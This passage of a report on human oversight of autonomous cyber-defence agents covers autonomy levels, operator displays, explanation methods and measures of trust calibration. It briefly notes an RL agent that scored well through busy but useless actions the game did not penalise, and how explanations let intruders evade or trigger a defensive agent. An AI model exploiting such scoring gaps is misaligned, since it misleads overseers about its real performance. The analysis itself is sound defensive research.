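One division of work may not suit a whole incident. Responders often follow a checklist in the early hours, but later they may face an intruder doing something nobody has seen before. *Adapt and Overcome* (Hauptman et al., 2023) examines how people think an AI teammate's autonomy should change during incident response. In a survey, 103 participants responded to ten short scenarios describing an AI teammate with different levels of autonomy. The researchers then interviewed 22 of them about how an adaptive agent would affect a team's performance and cohesion.

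The researchers concluded that a team can set the agent's autonomy according to the phase of its work. Where formal procedures exist and tasks are predictable, the team can fix the level beforehand, but less defined work needs more human oversight. They also found that people wanted an agent to adapt dynamically, much as a human colleague would.

This fits what is known about RL agents, which do best in situations that resemble their training. But predictable work, such as restoring a server from a backup, is not always safe to delegate. The study is also a better guide to what participants would accept than to what would work, because they gave opinions about imaginary teammates and did not defend a network.

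*A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) takes a similar approach, matching five levels of autonomy to human roles and to trust thresholds for each task. It illustrates the scheme with a language-model assistant on a simulated network. Hauptman's 2025 review also cites an experiment in which teams performed far better when they could change an agent's autonomy themselves, but notes that most research on human-AI teams has used games or low-risk settings.

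Changing the arrangement during an attack creates a new risk. Suppose 12 requests are waiting for approval when a supervisor switches the agent to a two-minute veto window. If the software applies the new setting to existing requests, 12 countdowns start at once, and the agent could isolate 12 machines before the analyst has judged more than three or four. The tactical director who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 made a similar mistake about which mode was active. A new setting should therefore apply only to new requests, and everyone on duty should know about the change before it takes effect.

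### Experiments with human defenders

In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) of Carnegie Mellon University introduced a game in which people play the defender in a CAGE scenario. A table lists each machine and its last detected activity. Players pick a machine, choose to monitor, analyse, remove or restore, and then see how many points they lost in the last round.

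*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) compared 120 human players with a cognitive agent, software that imitates how people learn from experience. The agent stores each situation with the action it took and the result. In a new situation, it retrieves similar memories, gives more weight to the ones it recalls most easily, and picks the action with the best expected result. The researchers ran 40 copies of the agent through 2,000 games in each condition. Each person played seven games of 25 steps.

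People and cognitive agents both initially lost more points to an attacker that headed straight for its target than to one that tried to gain control of every machine, and both improved more against the direct attacker. People learned more efficiently than the agents. An agent that learns as people do might be easier for a human partner to predict, which would be useful in a team, but this experiment couldn't test that because each person defended alone.

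The game also left out two of the main difficulties of a real incident. The human experiment had no simulated users, so players did not have to distinguish innocent activity from an attack. Yet ignoring false alerts was what people did best in Nyberg and colleagues' test with 37 virtual machines. The game advanced only when the player clicked, so it provides no evidence about veto windows.

Du and colleagues have since studied people working with cognitive agents, in a 2025 paper cited in *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026). Aref and colleagues tested a looser form of cooperation, in which a person makes the decisions with the help of a model's forecasts. Eighty software and IT workers each played 40 rounds against an attacker that learned by RL, choosing one of six points in a cloud system to defend in each round. Half also saw probabilities for how the attack might move through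 the system, calculated from a model of the attacker.

The forecasts produced no statistically reliable gain in the share of data protected. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker was no longer acting mostly at random, the difference was 0.015, well within what chance would produce. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Participants also chose which version of the game to join, which could have biased the comparison either way.

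Players were more likely to defend the same point again after a success than after a failure, but the automated defenders did not show this pattern. An attacker who noticed it might attack a different point. An agent working with a person could compensate by covering the points that the person tends to abandon, though this was not tested in the experiment.

The NATO exercise in Estonia came closer to real teamwork. Blakely and colleagues gave their prototype agent to three of the six teams, chosen at random. Random assignment strengthens the comparison, but three teams per group is very few. Even if every team with the agent had outperformed every team without it, that would happen by chance one time in 20. Part of the evaluation also relied on participants' own reports.

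This evidence doesn't show which of the four arrangements works best in cyber defence. Du's players had no agent to supervise, and Aref's received forecasts but no recommended action. A unit choosing between approval and a veto window will have to compare them itself, using the same attacks and analysts for each.

### Tulpa's interviews and console

ARCD's work on teaming came closest to covering all the arrangements. The company Tulpa led it, with specialists in human sciences and autonomous cyber defence. They interviewed more than ten people from the military to identify early requirements, then began building a console for managing defensive agents at different levels of autonomy in simulated scenarios.

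Frazer-Nash's newsletter gives the project two aims. One was to understand how agents should work beside operators with varying levels of skill. The other was to plan a route from present capabilities to what the programme calls "full auto" cyber defence. The console covers much more than the moment of approval:

1. Before an incident, users configure the agent and define its policy, here meaning the rules it should follow.
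2. While it runs, they monitor its performance and correct its behaviour.
3. Afterwards, they wind the agent down and review what it did.

This design is sensible because operators can fix the causes of bad requests as well as answer them. If the agent keeps asking to isolate the same backup server, correcting its behaviour once takes less attention than refusing the request every night. Only a trial can establish whether an operator under attack has time to correct an agent.

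The project was still under way at the end of 2024. Frazer-Nash reported in May 2025 that military users had since evaluated the teaming prototypes, but only the design is public. No published results show how quickly users responded, which level of autonomy they preferred or whether they caught the agent's mistakes. The requirements from the interviews are also unpublished, so other organisations can copy the console's outline but can't see what the interviews taught its designers.

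Tulpa's other ARCD work suggests why such a console might be necessary. Its team of language-model agents defended a simulated network better than a strong RL algorithm, averaging −125.4 against the algorithm's −273. Yet the language models often chose unpredictable or inappropriate actions, which Tulpa thought limited their use in high-risk settings. One agent, the "Green Advocate", seems from its name to have represented the network's ordinary users, whom CAGE 4 also calls green. An operator would still need to check that such an agent understood what those users were doing at the time.

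QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025), published a month after ARCD ended, lists teaming between agents and human cyber operators among the areas that need more work before deployment. The US Army's *Forging the Future* describes a roadmap for Army Cyber Command that runs from assisted operations to semi-autonomous agents by 2033. The command already had supervised agents on its networks by October 2026, so its analysts may need a tested way of sharing the work with them long before 2033.

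## Choose what the operator sees

An analyst who has 40 seconds to judge a request could spend all of them reading about 150 words, and would then have no time to check whether the words were true. The screen therefore has to leave out most of what engineers could show about an agent. What to leave out depends on the operator's task:

| Task | Question | Time available | Useful display |
|---|---|---|---|
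| Deciding during an incident | Should this action go ahead? | Seconds or minutes | The action, the main evidence, the likely effects and a quick way to check them |
| Reviewing afterwards | Was the action sensible, given what the agent could observe? | Hours | A replay of the agent's observations and choices |
| Debugging in development | What has the agent learned to do? | Days | Patterns across thousands of simulated attacks |

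Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, reports that an ARCD project reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers built one view for following an agent step by step and another for reviewing its actions afterwards, and found that the two needed different designs.

### What to show during an incident

The best-known guide to the first task is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has a level for each:

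| Level | What the operator learns | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current action and goal | It will isolate the file server at 02:06 to contain an intruder |
| 2 | Its reasons | The server contacted 48 machines in a minute, and no backup is due |
| 3 | The projected outcome and the uncertainty | Staff will lose access to files; 31 of the last 50 similar alerts were real |

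An RL agent supplies little more than the action at level 1. Engineers have to build the rest from other sources, such as the depot's backup schedule and its record of past alerts.

Experiments give the model qualified support. In a 2016 study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, volunteers directed unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommended plans. The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because it lacked information that the volunteers had. As the researchers added levels, the volunteers performed better and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

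In the same year, Julia Wright and colleagues had volunteers guide a convoy with a route-planning agent that was right 66% of the time. Volunteers who saw the agent's reasons performed better and showed less automation bias than those who saw none, but when the researchers added more detail to the reasons, performance fell and automation bias rose. Both studies used scripted agents, so the stated reasons were accurate. Somebody would have to work out an RL agent's reasons before showing them to operators.

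### Replays and Shapley values

Revell lists three ways to explain why an RL defender acted: scenario replay, Shapley values and reward decomposition.

Scenario replay shows what the agent observed and did at each moment of a recorded incident. Engineers can also change one observation and run the policy again. If removing the failed logins from the record lowers the probability of isolating the server from 0.7 to 0.2, those logins influenced the agent's decision. The method is easy to follow, but it can mislead when two observations work together, because removing either one may have a large effect.

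Shapley values deal with this by dividing the credit among the observations. The software adds the observations one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the policy isolates a server with probability 0.10 on an ordinary night, 0.30 with many new connections, 0.20 with failed logins, and 0.70 with both. The new connections add 0.20 if they are added first and 0.50 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is 0.35. The failed logins add 0.10 or 0.40, so their Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

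With 50 observations there are more than a quadrillion combinations, so software has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample. The values also depend on what the engineers choose as an ordinary night. A Shapley value measures how much an observation moved the policy, and that observation may have nothing to do with an intruder. For example, if the time of day has the largest value, the analyst has learned something useful about the agent but has no new information about the server.

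### Isolate or restore: decomposing the reward

Reward decomposition explains a choice by the consequences the agent expects. Engineers split the reward into parts and train a separate estimate for each:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. Each numbered Q is one part of that total. In cyber defence, every part is often a loss, as in CAGE 2.

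Suppose the depot's agent wants to restore the file server, while the analyst would only isolate it. The estimates might be:

| Part of the reward | Isolate | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder controls the server | −9 | −2 |
| Staff cannot reach their files | −5 | −4 |
| Recent work is lost | 0 | −3 |
| Total | −14 | −9 |

The agent prefers restoring by 5 points, and the analyst can now see where it and the analyst disagree. The 3-point penalty for lost work may be right on an ordinary night. But if the last backup failed and a full day's orders are at risk, the true loss could be far higher. If it exceeds 8 points, isolation is the better choice.

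The first row shows a different problem. The reward still subtracts 9 points for an intruder on the server after isolation, when the intruder can do little. If the depot's staff think the penalty should be 1 point, isolating totals −6 and scores better than restoring. The engineers should then correct the reward and retrain the agent.

This makes decomposition more useful for review and development than for a two-minute veto window. It also takes extra work. The PPO algorithm, for example, learns action probabilities and an estimate of how good the overall situation is, so engineers have to train the estimates for each action separately. Those estimates can be wrong, and they omit anything the reward omits, so a breakdown of the CAGE 2 reward would have no row for stolen data.

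### Predicting what an agent is trying to do

Another approach infers an unfamiliar agent's goal from its behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), researchers trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict agents' next moves in simple simulated worlds from observations of their behaviour. In one test, it received only single actions from at most ten earlier episodes.

Swaby, Stewart and colleagues at BAE Systems adapted the idea for computer networks of any size in *Machine Theory of Mind for Autonomous Cyber-Defence* (2024). Their model uses past attacks to predict which machine an attacker is targeting and the route it will take. They score a predicted route by measuring how far its probabilities would have to move through the network to match the real route, then dividing by the distance between the two machines farthest apart. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.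 If all the probability has to move two links in a network eight links across, the prediction scores 0.25.

In an abstract simulation, the model predicted the goals and behaviour of attackers it had not seen before. Revell describes more mixed earlier results from this ARCD project. The model predicted which user the attacker was targeting more accurately than which machine, and its predictions of the user were more accurate on networks of 90 machines than on networks of 30. The team suspected that the defender often won on the small networks, which made the attacker's goal harder to infer.

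Such forecasts could help fill level 3 of the display, since an analyst who knows where an intruder is heading can judge whether isolating the file server will help, but they do not explain the defensive agent. Engineers could train a similar model on the defender's behaviour, but they already have its policy and can usually run it in a simulator instead.

### ARCD's other explainability projects

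One ARCD team recorded which units in the agent's neural network were active when it chose each action. From these recordings, they could work out part of what the agent had registered about the network it was defending. However, the later layers discard information that is unimportant to the policy, so this method can't recover everything the agent observed.

Another team tried to avoid the problem with a logic tensor network, which combines a neural network with logical rules that people can read and query. Revell reports that its interface was clear and that users could question the model case by case. However, the model was poor at identifying malicious insiders, partly because their behaviour overlapped with that of innocent staff. A clear explanation of a poor judgement could still persuade an analyst who had no other evidence.

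The team working on explanations for RL drew a related lesson, that evaluators must judge an explanation separately from the agent it explains. Suppose an agent isolates servers largely because it is two in the morning. An explanation that reveals this is excellent even though the agent is bad. If evaluators ask only whether analysts were satisfied, the analysts may mark down the explanation for the agent's fault, or prefer a more sensible reason that the policy never used. A fairer test would show analysts good and bad decisions, each with an accurate explanation, and count how often they accept the good ones and reject the bad.

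In October 2023, when most of the projects were still under way, Frazer-Nash said the outcome let users understand a "surface level reason" for an action and what the agent understands about its context. Revell says evaluations with users found that people also needed to see the context and possible remedies, but gives no figures on whether they made better decisions.

### Finding faults during development

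There is clearer evidence that explanations help engineers. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025), Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues examined two of the best entries in CAGE 2 by recording the true state of every machine before and after each action.

About 56% of the winning agent's actions were attempts to remove malicious processes. Remove works only where the attacker has ordinary user access, so fewer than one in 200 of these attempts (0.26% of all the agent's actions) could have worked. The agent still won because the game doesn't penalize a useless Remove. An operator watching the agent might well trust it for the wrong reason, because it looks very busy.

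Claypoole and colleagues also found that 65–70% of the two agents' restorations were on machines where Remove would have been enough and would have avoided the one-point penalty for restoring. These choices may have been reasonable, since the agents could not always tell how much access the attacker had. For example, if Remove would fail a third of the time, and each failure would leave the attacker in full control of a server for more than three steps at a loss of one point per step, restoring would lose fewer points on average. To distinguish sensible caution from waste, engineers need to compare what the agent observed with the attacker's actual access.

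*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a web tool that makes this comparison. Users can train an agent in CAGE 2 without writing code, then plot its reward over the whole run, its sequence of actions in any game, and how often it used each action. The last plot would show if an agent had settled on a single response. At any step, users can also open two network diagrams side by side, one showing the state the agent perceived and the other showing the true state.

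The tool works only after training has finished, and it supports two RL algorithms. Tholl and colleagues say it increases confidence in operational settings, but they report no test with users. The comparison also could not work during a real attack, because nobody has a diagram of the true state. The tool is probably most useful to operators for reviewing simulated attacks with the engineers, where an analyst can point out a wasteful habit before anyone gives the agent authority.

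### Whether explanations lead to justified trust

Many researchers expect explanations to help people tell good advice from bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in the evidence for this. In earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

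They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people online. In judging whether beer reviews were positive, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were 89% accurate. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, people were 88% accurate, a difference that chance could easily produce.

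That average combined opposite effects on beer reviews and law-school admission questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, accuracy on the AI's mistakes was 5% higher with explanations than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who learned to ignore the AI.

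They also tried showing the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall, perhaps because doubting an answer doesn't reveal the right one. For the depot, an explanation that lists only the evidence for an intruder is in effect an argument for isolation, so the screen should show the evidence for a harmless cause just as prominently.

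Confidence displays have a somewhat better record. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. They switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see the figure trusted the AI about equally at every confidence level.

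Their final answers were still no more accurate, because people were less accurate than the AI even where it was least confident. A depot analyst who can phone the dispatch office can get information the AI lacks, so accuracy might improve there. Zhang and colleagues found that Shapley explanations improved neither trust nor accuracy, but they tested them on only nine people, too few to rule out a useful effect.

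The displayed confidence also has to match the agent's accuracy. In this experiment, the AI's stated probabilities closely matched how often it was right. An RL policy's 0.9 for isolating a server is the probability that it will choose that action, not that the action is correct. Displaying it as "90% confident" would be worse than displaying nothing.

### Two studies closer to military and security work

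In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) tested professionals from the US intelligence community. Imagery analysts counted four-door cars in satellite photographs with advice from an AI. Some saw only the AI's count, while others saw a table of statistics for six models, with instructions for picking the best one. Analysts with the table averaged 3.94 errors, compared with 6.06 for those without it, but they did not rely on the advice more.

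This result supports explanations less than it appears to, because the advice was random, centred on the correct count, and the table had no real reasoning to explain. The table may have just made the analysts count more carefully. Only 47 of the 75 who began the study finished it.

In a second experiment, 124 analysts and editors looked for mistakes in texts, and Hood let half of them choose the format. About 68% of those with a choice preferred the simple version. About 89% of those with a choice completed the task, compared with 45% of those without, which suggests that operators may welcome some control over the display. But the experiment is a weak basis for a design rule. More than half of the group without a choice dropped out, so the people who finished in each group can't be fairly compared. The monograph also reports the same averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for both errors and self-reported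 reliance, and its summary contradicts its results on which format people said they relied on more.

The study closest to the depot's situation is even weaker. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) ran the alert-sorting experiment mentioned earlier. They report that participants accepted assertive wording more readily than hedged wording, and that those who saw an early error stayed sceptical even after the tool improved.

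However, they do not state how many people took part or give any statistics, and not all the participants were security analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who saw an early misleading recommendation with people who did not. It is hard to see how both can be true. The findings are plausible, and a unit loses nothing by avoiding assertive wording, but it should test the effect with its own analysts before relying on it.

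### Displays that reduce over-reliance

Newer work does not suggest that explanations have become much more effective. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions, saw an AI's answer and then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although they had been told the AI was about 76% accurate. Their confidence rose anyway, but *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found no such rise from explanations, so the effect may depend on the task. The 2026 result is also imprecise because its published statistics imply only about 27 participants.

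Two other approaches are more promising. The first is to make people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A unit that picks its display by asking operators which they like could therefore reject the most useful one.

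An analyst who decides first and is confidently wrong may be hard to correct. In the 2026 study, each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Deciding first also takes time, so the depot could require it before restoring the file server, which can wait, but not during the two-minute veto window.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects over-reliance. In five experiments with 731 people, an AI suggested routes through mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made spotting a wrong route much easier than solving the maze. At the depot, a list of Shapley values gives the analyst more to interpret, while showing tonight's backup schedule beside the alert can let them settle the question at a glance. Neither study involved security work, but the principle is easy to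 apply.

### Explanations as an attack route

A display that helps an analyst understand the agent can also help an intruder. If Shapley values show that a burst of new connections triggers isolation, an intruder who reads them knows to spread slowly. An intruder who wants the file server offline knows to imitate such a burst so that the agent isolates the server.

Explanations can also leak a model's training data. In an inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs that data from the model's outputs, which here include its explanations. For a network defender, the data might describe which machines normally communicate with each other. Revell reports that an ARCD team tried three defences, which disguised the data by shuffling its features, shifting them with a cipher or adding noisy ones. The best combination of two raised the attacker's reconstruction error by an average of 33%. At that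 rate, an error of 15% would rise to about 20%, which might still be accurate enough to help the attacker. Revell gives no figure for how useful the explanations remained to analysts.

The depot can reduce both risks by keeping detailed explanations on a separate review system and limiting who may query it. The incident screen also needs protection from tampering. An intruder who can alter it could add a fake backup to tonight's schedule, and the analyst would veto the right action for what looked like a good reason.

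## Measure whether trust is calibrated

To find out whether operators rely on an agent sensibly, a unit has to compare how far they trust or rely on it with how dependable it is. Most measures of trust leave out the agent's dependability. Asking operators if they are happy with the agent can't replace the comparison, because people tend to dislike the displays that best protect them from over-reliance.

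### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, catalogued 30 ways to measure trust, which fall into three families:

| Family | Example at the depot | What it captures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | The analyst rates the agent after a shift | The analyst's attitude, as they report it | Memory, bias and the wording of the questions |
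| Behaviour | Software logs what the analyst accepts, checks or overrides | Reliance | Workload, risk and the analyst's confidence in their own skill |
| Physiological signals | A camera tracks how often the analyst looks at the agent's window | Attention, stress or surprise | Anything else that is stressful or draws the eye |

The families of measures can disagree even when each measurement is accurate. People tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Suppose a senior analyst rates their trust in the agent at 6 out of 10 and in their own judgement at 8, while a junior analyst rates them at 5 and 3. The senior analyst trusts the agent more but will probably override it more often.

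Response times can also be ambiguous. Researchers treat quick acceptance of advice as a sign of trust, but also a slow reaction to an alarm, because the person had stopped paying attention. *ESCAPE with PARTNER* (Marble, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a virtual-reality game in which 28 people solved puzzles with a human or software teammate. About 90% wanted a human for a deciding round, but they generally couldn't tell which teammate they had just played with, so their choice probably reflected their expectations of software more than their experience of it. The results are preliminary, partly because one puzzle was too hard.

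Measures of trust can also disagree because of timing. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two earlier studies of self-driving vehicles. In one, questionnaires, behaviour and heart rate hardly agreed, perhaps because heart rate responds over a longer period and also reflects stress and workload. In the other, people spent more time watching a parking system that they said they trusted less. Eye movements are more clearly linked to checking than heart rate is, so DARPA's count of how often pilots looked outside was a sensible choice.

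Stites and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity while people watched a simulated algorithm make mistakes. One late response was larger when the algorithm was right 90% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, but two earlier error responses did not vary with reliability. No known brain signal is specific to trust. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure, and recommend pairing behaviour with a questionnaire. For the depot, that means logging decisions and asking a few questions at the end of a shift, since *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes questionnaires as too intrusive to use during real work.

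### The Jian trust scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-statement checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate each statement, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust and seven express trust. Jian and colleagues found that the two sets of ratings were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

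In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether trust and distrust can be combined into a single score. They showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars behaving well or badly. Trust and distrust had a correlation of only −0.70, and a model with separate factors for the two fitted the answers much better than a model with one factor. The researchers strongly advise against using a single score.

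Suppose an analyst has learned that the agent blocks connections well but restores servers badly, and rates every trust and distrust statement 6. Reversing the distrust ratings turns each of them into a 2, so the overall score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12, or about 4.3. A newcomer with no opinion, who answers 4 throughout, scores 4.0. The two scores are close even though the analyst knows the agent's strengths and weaknesses and the newcomer does not.

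Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence for two factors. People sometimes misread negatively worded statements, and this alone can split the answers into two groups. Kohn and colleagues report other problems with the scale, including a bias towards positive answers and less sensitivity than some alternatives.

Even a perfect version of the scale could not show whether trust is calibrated, because nobody knows what score an agent that is right 85% of the time deserves. The depot should also ask a question whose answer it can check against its records, such as "If the agent isolated 100 servers, how many would have needed isolating?"

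### Counting errors of reliance

Behaviour is easier to compare with the agent's performance. Once reviewers have established which recommendations were right, they can calculate two rates:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Suppose two operators each receive the same 200 recommendations, of which 170 are right.

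| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 170 | 165 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 30 | 24 | 6 |
| All recommendations accepted | 94.5% | 78% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 3% | 12% |
| Correct final actions | 85.5% | 87% |

B ends with slightly more correct actions than A, but the difference is only three decisions in 200 and could easily be chance. The difference in over-reliance is far too large to be chance. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would see neither difference, and might conclude that A had learned to work with the agent and B was resisting it.

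The last row is accurate only if rejecting wrong advice leads to the right action and rejecting right advice leads to a wrong one. That is true when the only choices are to isolate a machine or leave it alone. The depot's first alert had four possible responses, so an operator who correctly refused to restore the server could still choose badly among the other three. If B finds the right action after only half of the 24 correct rejections, B's total falls to 162, or 81%. On the same assumption, A's total is 168. Accepting every recommendation would give 170. To beat 170, each operator would have to find the right action after more than five in six of their correct rejections. Reviewers should therefore record what the operator did after rejecting a recommendation.

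### Recording the operator's own judgement first

If an analyst was already about to isolate a server when the agent recommended it, accepting the recommendation doesn't show whether the analyst relied on the agent. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can infer reliance only when the person's first decision differs from the AI's. The usual solution is to have people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, then let them change it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed did this. The method is well established, but almost all of these studies used novices, so the typical results may not apply to analysts.

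Suppose A and B had each chosen between isolating a machine and leaving it alone before they saw the recommendation:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first, out of 200 | 157 | 166 |
| Cases where the agent was right and the operator was wrong | 25 | 30 |
| Of these, operator switched to the agent's answer | 20 (80%) | 10 (33%) |
| Cases where the agent was wrong and the operator was right | 12 | 26 |
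| Of these, operator kept their own answer | 6 (50%) | 24 (92%) |
| Correct at the end, out of 200 | 171 | 174 |

Researchers call the first percentage relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. A's reliance on the agent looks different by these measures. A accepted 24 wrong recommendations but had already made the same mistake unaided in 18 of those cases, so A gave up a correct answer only six times. A also gained more from the agent, with 14 extra correct actions to B's eight.

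*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two causes of poor decisions in these disagreements. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A followed the agent in 26 of 37 disagreements, and the agent was right in 25 of the 37, so A followed it about as often as was justified. A's difficulty was telling when the agent was right. B followed the agent too rarely, in 12 of 56 disagreements, although it was right in 30.

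The two operators therefore need different help. Urging A to be more sceptical would probably make A reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones. A needs evidence that helps tell them apart, such as the backup schedule, while B needs to learn that the agent is right more often than B thinks. These figures overstate what even an ideal operator could achieve, since nobody could tell who was right in every disagreement. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is instead a person who makes the best use of the available information.

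Guo and colleagues re-analysed Bansal's earlier experiment with law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

They also recommend comparing a team with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Here that is the agent, at 85%, so A's 85.5% is only half a percentage point better than having no operator.

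Deciding before seeing the agent's recommendation tends to reduce over-reliance, so an analyst may rely on the agent more sensibly during the test than on an ordinary night. For actions that can wait, the depot could hide a random one in ten recommendations until the analyst has recorded an answer. It could then compare final decisions on those cases with decisions on the rest to see how much the test changes behaviour.

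### CRiDiT and its threshold

These rates are available only after reviewers have judged the recommendations. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to detect poor calibration while people were still working. Their software, whose full name is Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust, keeps two estimates between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

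About 85% of the weight in the human estimate comes from whether the person accepts or rejects each answer, and the rest comes from their ratings. The machine estimate changes when an observer records evidence for or against the system. If the human estimate exceeds the machine estimate by more than a threshold, the software displays a warning to verify the output. If it is lower by more than the same threshold, the software displays a message that the person can generally rely on the system. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

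Fifteen people tried it with a chatbot, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher sometimes introduced faults or corrections. The results were discouraging:

- The gap was outside the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps. An analyst who saw a warning that often would soon learn to ignore it.
- A warning alone left estimated human trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps where the software had detected over-trust.
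- The machine's estimated trustworthiness fell 25 times, and human trust did not change in 16 of those cases.
- Every session began in "under-trust". Ding and colleagues had set the machine's initial score to 0.925, its result on a general knowledge test, while the participants' initial scores averaged 0.658.

Some apparent over-trust also came from the order of the updates. In one legal session, a fault lowered the machine estimate to 0.49 while human trust stayed at 0.88, but the faulty answer was not yet on the screen. Human trust fell to 0.65 at the next step, once the participant had seen the answer.

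Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between human trust and the machine's score in all six cases of over-trust where the researchers tried it. But a correction automatically raised the machine's score, and human trust also rose in three of the six cases, so the gap narrowed without people becoming more careful. Ding and colleagues conclude that readers can't tell from a single number which of the two estimates is responsible for a gap, and they want the next version to keep the evidence behind each estimate.

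The study tested the software rather than its users, and it included no network defenders. A version for the depot would need to start from the agent's record on each kind of action instead of a general test. It would still rate a busy analyst who approves everything as trusting, because its estimate of human trust depends mostly on acceptance.

### Calibration by contextual bandits

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses an option based on the circumstances, receives a reward and adjusts its future choices. Unlike full reinforcement learning, it assumes that its choice does not affect the next situation. Henrique and Santos (2025) use one in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* to determine whose opinion to trust in each case. The algorithm receives the details of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI, then predicts the best answer. It marks each opinion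 that matches its prediction as one to trust.

They measure calibration by the reward a team missed:

trust calibration distance = reward from the best possible decisions − reward obtained

With one point for each correct action, the distance is the number of errors each operator made, which is 29 for operator A and 26 for operator B. A's total includes the 18 cases where A and the agent were both wrong. An operator who knew exactly how dependable the agent was would still score badly on a night of ambiguous alerts, so the distance measures decision quality more than the accuracy of trust.

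Henrique and Santos tested the method on existing data from three experiments, in which people predicted the outcomes of speed dates, estimated whether released defendants would break their terms, or diagnosed lesions from videos of the bowel. They report 10–38% more reward, which roughly matches the gain over the AI alone. Based on their tables, the gain over the human-AI teams was 14–51%. In the medical data, the doctors were right about 80% of the time alone and 85% with the AI. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, and the best bandit algorithm 96%.

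Those gains come from the best of three algorithms, and a different one was best on each dataset. The decision-tree algorithm did best on the defendants but was right only 40% of the time on the speed dates, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 8,619 diagnoses also came from only 504 videos, so the data included each lesion about 17 times on average. If the details given to the algorithm were enough to identify a lesion, it may have memorised some of the answers.

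Nobody has shown these trust indications to people while they were making decisions. An analyst who saw them would also have to decide how far to trust this second automated adviser. The method also needs prompt, accurate feedback on every decision, which Henrique and Santos recognise is often unavailable. It assumes that one choice doesn't affect the next situation, which is wrong for an intrusion because isolating a server changes what the intruder can do.

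### Rare failures

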